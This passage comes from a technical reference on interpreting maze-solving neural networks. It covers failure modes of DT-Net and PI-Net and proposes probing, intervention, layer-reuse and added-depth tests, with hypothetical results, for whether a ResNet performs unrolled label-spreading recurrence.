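In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When the start could have more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. For both networks, accuracy fell further as the number of open neighbours increased, and extra iterations did not help. This may be because the only open cell next to the start was always on the route during training, so the networks never had to reject a cell next to the start.

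Both networks also failed on every maze with a loop, because they included the loop in their answer. More iterations made no difference here either, since repeating an operation can extend it to longer paths but can't add a step it lacks. Dead-end filling, which DT-Net's outputs closely resemble, also leaves loops in its answer.

PI-Net's internal state consistently stopped changing after it finished a maze. On most of the larger mazes, DT-Net instead kept alternating between two states, or between two loops of states, even after more than 3,000 iterations. Its answers could still be correct throughout, because different internal states can produce the same output. If a network alternates between two states, comparing successive iterations would suggest that it never settles, even though its state is almost the same every second iteration.

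## Tests that would identify unrolled recurrence

To show that an ordinary ResNet runs an unrolled tracing procedure, an experimenter needs evidence that (a) a label advances from layer to layer and (b) the layers perform the same operation. The four tests below go from weakest to strongest evidence. Arrival times and interventions test claim (a), layer reuse tests claim (b), and adding layers to handle longer paths tests both. The methods come mostly from research on transformers and recurrent networks. The adaptations to mazes are this reference's own proposals, as are the predictions and hypothetical numbers given without a source.

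*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides the closest template for such a protocol. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track objects through a series of *T* shuffles, and worked out in advance how well a probe at layer *l* could identify the arrangement after each shuffle under each candidate algorithm. If the network handles one shuffle per layer, the probe succeeds for *l*/*T* of the arrangements. If the network combines shuffles into stretches that double in length at each layer, the probe succeeds for 2ˡ/*T* of them. If it uses a parallel method of fixed depth, the probe succeeds for all of them after the same few layers.

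The trained models matched the doubling pattern. Some also first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, a shortcut that rules out half of the arrangements. Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence of an algorithm. A network that shows the doubling pattern may be doing something more complicated than joining stretches.

Suppose a ResNet with 40 blocks, each with two 3 by 3 convolutions, is trained to classify two marks in a maze as connected or unconnected. Every block has one position per maze cell. Below, a layer means one of these blocks.

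### Arrival times

At every layer, the experimenter trains a linear probe to classify each open cell as connected or unconnected to the start mark, using only the activations at that cell. Each maze has two separate sets of corridors and appears twice in the data, once with the start mark in each set. A cell connected in one version is unconnected in the other, so the probe cannot classify cells from the wall layout alone.

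The experimenter then groups the test cells by path distance and finds the first layer at which the probe reaches, say, 90% accuracy for each group. To separate path distance from straight-line distance, the experimenter needs mazes with winding corridors and a sample in which long paths are as common among cells that are near the mark in a straight line as among cells that are far from it.

Here is a hypothetical result for four groups of cells, with straight-line distance measured along a row or column:

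| Path distance | Straight-line distance | First successful layer | Best fit to path distance | Best fit to its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 4 | 19 | 19 | 17.4 |

The fourth column is 3 + *d*/2, where *d* is path distance. The first three layers register the walls and the mark, and the label then spreads two cells per layer, the most that two 3 by 3 convolutions allow. Straight-line distance explains only 4% of the variance in arrival layer, so growth of the receptive field is a poor explanation for when the label reaches a cell.

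A logarithmic fit is harder to reject, because it explains 92% of the variance even though the true relation is linear. It predicts arrivals that are too early at both ends of the range and too late in the middle. The test needs long paths, where the two fits diverge. At a path distance of 64, the linear fit predicts arrival at layer 35 and the logarithmic fit predicts layer 22.

For segment joining in a convolutional network, the prediction also has to include the time it takes to move segments across the grid. The fairest comparison is to simulate joining on every test maze and use the simulated arrival times in the fit.

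Testing for dead-end filling requires a different probe, which classifies cells as on or off the route between the marks. The layer at which it first classifies an off-route cell correctly should track the round in which the filling rule deletes that cell, regardless of the cell's distance from the start. A fixed-depth method would give the same arrival layer for all distances. A shortcut based on the overall layout might give no arrival layer, because it never represents which individual cells are connected.

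The slope of the line can also be informative. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent transformers to combine a sequence of operations and give the running result at every position. They measured when each result stopped changing. Correct results advanced along the sequence as a front, at close to the minimum speed that training required. The front moved one position per iteration when the number of iterations equalled the sequence length, two with half as many iterations, and four with a quarter. If ordinary ResNets behave the same way, a deeper one trained on the same mazes should have a slower front. This is only a conjecture, because these transformers repeated a single block and ordinary ResNets do not.

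Three comparisons guard against errors in the probes. An untrained copy of the ResNet shows how much the probe can compute from the maze without learned features. The hand-written network of Ringel and de Bem should produce a straight line, and a hand-written stack of dead-end filling layers should not. Zhang and colleagues similarly calibrated their measure on a network that received one input symbol per iteration, and therefore had to compute serially, and got a slope of exactly 1.

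Even a well-calibrated probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object (discussed in Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*).

A probe can also miss information stored at positions it doesn't read. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer, for example, accumulated the route at its last position. In a maze network, the experimenter should therefore also train probes at the two marks and look for a label spreading from either one.

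Each training run needs its own plot, because averages over runs can hide differences too. Some of the language models Li and colleagues trained learned different algorithms even though only the order of the training data differed.

### Interventions

A stronger test of claim (a) is to insert a label at a cell that shouldn't have one and see where it spreads. The experimenter runs the network on the same maze twice, once with the start mark on the target path and once with it on the distractor. At a chosen layer, they copy the activations of one labelled distractor cell from the second run into the first. Since the walls are the same in both runs, the copied activations differ from the ones they replace mainly in the label.

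Suppose the second mark is on the distractor, so the correct answer in the first run is no. With *z* for the network's score for "connected", the size of the effect is

(*z*_changed − *z*_original) / (*z*_donor − *z*_original),

where the donor is the run that supplied the label. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the inserted label did as much as moving the start mark. Li and colleagues used a measure of this form. The same formula works for a probe's score at any cell, which shows how far the label has travelled.

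If the network spreads labels, an inserted label should move outward in both directions at the speed found from the arrival times. In the hypothetical network, a label inserted at layer 20 has 20 layers left and can travel 40 cells. It should change the answer if the second mark is 30 cells away, but not if it is 50 cells away.

In a network that joins segments, the false connection should spread many steps in one round of joining. If the current reach is 16, every cell within 16 steps already has the altered cell on its list, so all of them pick up the false connection in the next round.

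A network that fills dead ends has no label for "connected to the start". Its cells are either open or deleted, and changes to them have the opposite effects from changes to a label:

| Change to one cell | Label spreading | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|
| Add a label, or reopen a deleted cell | The label moves outward | The cell is deleted again in the next round |
| Remove a label well behind the front, or delete a cell on the route | Neighbouring cells restore the label | The deletion moves outward along the route |

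A deletion moves outward because it leaves a new dead end on each side of the gap, just as erasing the start mark leaves a dead end at the start.

Erasing activations also helps to distinguish spreading from joining. If the experimenter removes the label from the ten cells just behind the front, a front that moves two cells per layer should fall five layers behind. Erasing cells ahead of the front should make no difference, because the label has not reached them yet. In both cases, the experimenter avoids erasing the walls by resetting the cells to their activations from an early layer, just after the network has encoded the maze.

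The same reset would slow down a network that joins segments. Suppose a corridor ends 60 steps from the start and the network doubles its reach at every layer. After layer 4, the start's list reaches cell 16. Without the reset, it reaches cell 32 at layer 5 and the end at layer 6. If the experimenter resets every cell beyond 16 to its layer-0 state after layer 4, the list still reaches cell 32 at layer 5, because cell 16 has kept its own list. It then reaches only cells 34, 38 and 46 at layers 6, 7 and 8, and the end at layer 9. In a network that fills dead ends, resetting a side branch would reopen its deleted cells, and the network would have to delete them again.

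Insertions of this kind have worked well in recurrent transformers. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to simulate small machines that change state with every input symbol. The networks computed the state after symbol *k* at iteration *k*. At iteration 8, Zhou and colleagues replaced the activations at position 8 with those from a different input. In each of ten networks, for all 237 pairs of inputs where the change should have made a difference, the remaining 24 positions followed the other input exactly.

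The timing of the insertion matters, however. In networks trained to give the correct state at every position, inserting activations at position 16 at iteration 16 redirected position 17 in 94.6% of cases, but inserting the same activations at iteration 20 never did. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the iteration 20 insertion and also reset position 17 to its own state from iteration 16, the success rate returned to 94.6%. The next position apparently has to be at the right stage to respond. In the maze test, the donor cell should therefore be at the front of its own run, and an insertion that fails at one layer is weak evidence against spreading.

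A moving front also does not always repair the gaps behind it. Zhang and colleagues corrupted results that the front had already passed. One kind of network restored them almost completely, while three other kinds almost never did. All four had a moving front, so the restored label in the table above is a prediction of the bare spreading rule rather than a requirement.

Hu and colleagues describe two further ways interventions can mislead. After an experimenter disables an attention head, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, which hides the head's normal role. The outcome can also depend on what replaces the original activations. The experimenter should therefore try more than one replacement and make the same changes in a corridor irrelevant to the answer, to measure the damage that any such change causes.

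### Layer reuse

To test claim (b), an experimenter can swap two middle layers, run one of them twice, or replace one with another. If the layers all perform the same operation, swapping them should barely hurt performance.

The test is only useful on paths that the network is still tracing at those layers. In the hypothetical network, the label crosses a 20-step path by layer 13, so removing layer 30 would probably change nothing, whatever layer 30 does. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in 64 recurrent transformers whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In every network that solved enough examples to test, skipping one iteration preserved all the correct answers. Similarity between successive iterations was also unrelated to accuracy on longer inputs. Once a network has settled on an answer, it will score well on both measures regardless of how it computed that answer.

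Removing a layer has a predictable effect on the longest paths. The hypothetical network uses three layers for preparation and then spreads the label two cells per layer, which gives it a reach of 74 cells. Removing one middle layer should reduce that to 72. A network that doubles its reach with each layer would lose half of it. A network that fills dead ends would fail only in mazes whose longest dead ends need every round of filling.

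If different layers pass the label in different directions, exchanging single layers will usually disrupt its spread. If the directions repeat in a cycle, exchanging whole cycles should preserve the spread, so the test should include exchanges of groups of two, three and four layers. In a network that relies on a shortcut, each layer may have a specialized job, in which case exchanges will cause errors on short paths as well as long ones.

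Swapping two layers directly can also fail even when they perform the same operation, because they may store information differently. One layer might keep the label in channel 1 and the map in channel 2, while a later layer does the reverse. If the first layer were moved to the later position, it would process the map as the label. A ResNet's skip connections discourage sudden changes in this arrangement, but it can still change gradually over many blocks.

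This is a change of coordinates. Let *h* be a common description of a cell, and let the activations after layer *l* be *Q*ₗ*h*, where *Q*ₗ is an invertible matrix. If every layer performs the same operation *F* on the common description, then layer *l* computes

*F*ₗ = *Q*ₗ *F* *Q*ₗ₋₁⁻¹.

To use layer 11 in place of layer 15, the experimenter has to translate layer 11's input with *Q*₁₀*Q*₁₄⁻¹ and its output with *Q*₁₅*Q*₁₁⁻¹. The *Q* matrices are unknown, so the experimenter has to train both translators.

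The danger is that a flexible translator could perform the spreading step itself, or even solve the maze, regardless of which layer is in the middle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to any deep network. In its experiments, even untrained networks matched the proposed algorithms almost perfectly.

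Restricting the translator to linear functions helps, but researchers disagree on how strict the restriction should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites neuroscientists who consider arbitrary linear translations too permissive. It also cites small recurrent networks whose representations are clearly non-linear, so a linear translator could miss a real match.

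For path tracing, the experimenter can use a more specific restriction and make each translator a linear function that works on one cell at a time and is the same for every cell. Such a translator cannot move a label between cells, so any movement has to come from the reused layer. The experimenter should train the translators on short paths and test them on long ones.

The translator's training target also matters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that training the translator only to reproduce the final output may make the test too forgiving, because the translator can get the right answer by exploiting quirks of the network. Matching activations at the point of exchange can make the test too strict, because it penalizes differences that later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching activations in the layers after the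 exchange. In a maze network, the front in those layers should be where it would have been without the exchange.

The most important baseline is an untrained layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring unwanted learning by connecting the translator to a network with random weights. This check is especially necessary for mazes, because a random 3 by 3 convolution with many channels already mixes neighbouring cells, and a linear translator might extract a spreading step from that mixture.

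Suppose the experimenter replaces layers 11 to 18 of the hypothetical network with eight translated copies of layer 10. If the layers all do the same thing, the reach should stay at 74. If the copies did nothing, it would fall to 58. Suppose that copies of an untrained layer give a reach of 62. A corrected score is then

(*R*_reused − *R*_random) / (*R*_original − *R*_random),

where *R* is the reach. A reach of 68 with the copies of layer 10 would look impressive beside 58, but the corrected score is only (68 − 62)/(74 − 62) = 0.5.

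A shared-block surrogate needs the same baseline. Layer reuse is the more direct test because the operation must come from one of the network's existing layers.

### Longer paths

The strongest test is to add copies of a middle layer and check whether the network can then trace longer paths. In the hypothetical network, ten more copies should raise the reach from 74 to 94 cells. The experimenter should insert the copies before the layers that produce the answer and keep the translators from the previous test without retraining them. Such an increase would be hard to explain unless the layer performs a step that the network can repeat.

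The other algorithms would gain in different ways, except for a shortcut, which should gain nothing. Each additional round of doubling should double the reach, as long as the network can store the longer lists and move them across the grid in time. Additional rounds of filling should let the network handle longer dead ends, but the length of the route should make no difference. If the label moves in a different direction at each layer, copying one layer should help only on paths that continue in that layer's direction.

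The longer paths should come from mazes of the same size with more winding corridors. A network that can repeat the tracing step as often as necessary may still fail on a bigger maze because of the maze's size. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to find which nodes of a graph are reachable. Networks that did well on the training sizes failed on larger graphs, but some of them generalized to searches that took more steps in graphs of the same size.

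Zhang and colleagues provide a version of the test for recurrent networks, using sequences of fixed length. In one group of networks, average accuracy on sequences of 32 operations was 69% after 8 iterations, about the number used in training. It rose to 97% after 16 iterations, because the front had time to reach the later positions, and then fell to 78% after 48.

That decline shows how the test can give a false negative, since extra steps may damage answers the network had already worked out. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to answer at iteration 32 were always correct then, but kept only 22% of those answers at iteration 64. Networks trained to answer at one randomly chosen position, rather than always at the last, kept 99.8%. If adding copies of a middle layer doesn't extend a ResNet's reach, the experimenter should check whether the front stopped or kept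 moving while the label behind it disappeared.

Separate weights may make this test harder to pass, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with an effective depth of 12 and different numbers of distinct blocks. When the total number of parameters was equal, networks with 12 distinct blocks were less accurate on long sequences than those that repeated one block (15% compared with 21%). When the width was equal, they were more accurate (26% compared with 21%). With accuracies this low, neither result is a good guide to a deep ResNet on mazes.

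### Four criteria for learned recursion

Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria for whether a recurrent network makes good use of additional iterations:

- **R1, extrapolation by iteration.** On problems harder than any in training, accuracy rises when the network runs for more iterations than it did in training. This rules out networks that succeed only because the new problems resemble the training examples.
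- **R2, stopping times that follow difficulty.** The answer takes longer to settle on harder problems, and the settled answer is correct. Longer settling times alone prove little, because the internal state of almost any network moves for longer on harder inputs.
- **R3, incremental computation.** The correct answer becomes steadily more likely from one iteration to the next. This rules out a network that guesses at the first iteration and then only polishes its guess.
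- **R4, a stable answer.** Further iterations neither change the answer nor make it worse.

They say that the criteria concern behaviour and that meeting them does not prove a network learned a particular algorithm. In a maze, spreading, repeated joining and dead-end filling could each satisfy all four criteria, if difficulty is measured by path distance for the first two and by dead-end length for the third. The criteria are therefore more useful for claim (b) than for claim (a).

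The graph experiment also leaves R1 open. Its hardest searches took 12 steps and the networks trained with 16 iterations, so no problem required more iterations than training had provided. The main network solved 92% of searches deeper than those in training and stayed at that level with up to 128 iterations, which supports R4. A version trained without a term that rewards a stable final state peaked at 97%, but its accuracy fell as iterations continued, by as much as 37 percentage points at one difficulty level.

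Testing a ResNet against R1 and R4 requires adding copies of a layer, while R2 and R3 need only a readout after each existing layer. A failure on R4 would be little evidence against claim (b), as would a high Divergence Index.

### Freezing pixels when their answers arrive

Under the bare spreading rule, a labelled cell never changes again, so freezing it should do no harm. Zhou and colleagues tried freezing labelled cells in a DT-Net, a recurrent maze solver released with *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and trained on 9 by 9 mazes with 30 iterations.

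They first ran the network normally and recorded the last iteration at which its prediction for each pixel changed. This arrival time averaged 6.2 iterations in 9 by 9 mazes and 19.7 in 33 by 33 mazes. They then ran the network again and held each pixel's internal state fixed from its arrival time onward, or from a few iterations later. As a control, they saved each pixel's answer when it arrived and left the internal state alone. The table gives the number of mazes solved out of 32 after 120 iterations:

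| Treatment | 9 by 9 | 33 by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32 | 19 |
| Save the answers only | 32 | 19 |
| Freeze at arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Freeze 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Freeze 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| Freeze every pixel at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

The saved answers were correct, so the failures came from holding the states fixed too soon. A pixel's state evidently has to keep changing for a few iterations after its answer is final, probably because other pixels depend on those changes. Zhou and colleagues did not identify what the changes do. The experiment used one trained network and only 32 mazes of each size.

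In a feedforward network, the arrival layer a probe finds for a cell may therefore come several layers before the cell can pass its label on. An experimenter can run the same test on a ResNet by setting the corrections at a cell to zero in every block after the label arrives there. If the network then gives a wrong answer, it may still be spreading a label, but the label involves more than one on-or-off value per cell.

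The average arrival times don't identify the algorithm. The larger mazes are 3.7 times as wide, and arrival took 3.2 times as long, an increase of 13.5 iterations. Doubling would need only about two to four more rounds, even if path distances grew as fast as the area of the maze, but each round could take several iterations in a convolutional network. Larger mazes also have longer dead ends. Accuracy on the 33 by 33 mazes was still rising at iteration 120, so some pixels had probably not reached their final answers. A plot of arrival time against path distance within each maze would be much more informative.

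### Predictions compared

The main predictions are as follows. "Reuse" means exchanging middle layers, with translators if necessary, on the longest paths the network can trace.

| Algorithm | Arrival times | Label inserted on a distractor | Reuse | Added copies of a middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading, same operation in every layer | Proportional to path distance | Moves outward at the speed of the front | Little effect | Reach grows by the same amount with each copy |
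| Spreading, different operations | In order of path distance, perhaps unevenly | Moves outward, perhaps in one direction at a time | Usually breaks the front | Little or no steady gain |
| Repeated segment joining | Grow with the logarithm of path distance, plus time to cross the grid | Jumps to all cells within the current reach | Little effect | Reach multiplies |
| Repeated dead-end filling | Follow the order of deletion | Disappears, while a deletion on the route moves outward | Little effect | Handles longer dead ends |
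| Shortcut or fixed-depth method | Same for all distances, or none | No steady outward movement | Usually causes errors at all distances | No gain |

The claim of unrolled label spreading would be justified if a network produced the whole first row in several training runs and untrained baselines did much worse. The inserted label would also have to change the network's answer, and the speed of the front would have to match across the tests. For example, if arrival times show the front moving two cells per layer, an inserted label should also move two cells per layer, and each added copy should extend the reach by two cells.

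If the results for arrival times and the inserted label match the first row but layer reuse fails, claim (a) holds and claim (b) is undecided, because the layers may do the same work in coordinates that a simple translator cannot convert. If layer reuse and added copies both work but an inserted label disappears, the network probably repeats a different operation, such as dead-end filling.

Arrival times that increase with path distance would not settle whether the network uses unrolled recurrence if no intervention changed its answer. Successfully reusing a layer would not settle it either if this worked only on paths that the network had already finished tracing, or if an untrained layer worked just as well.
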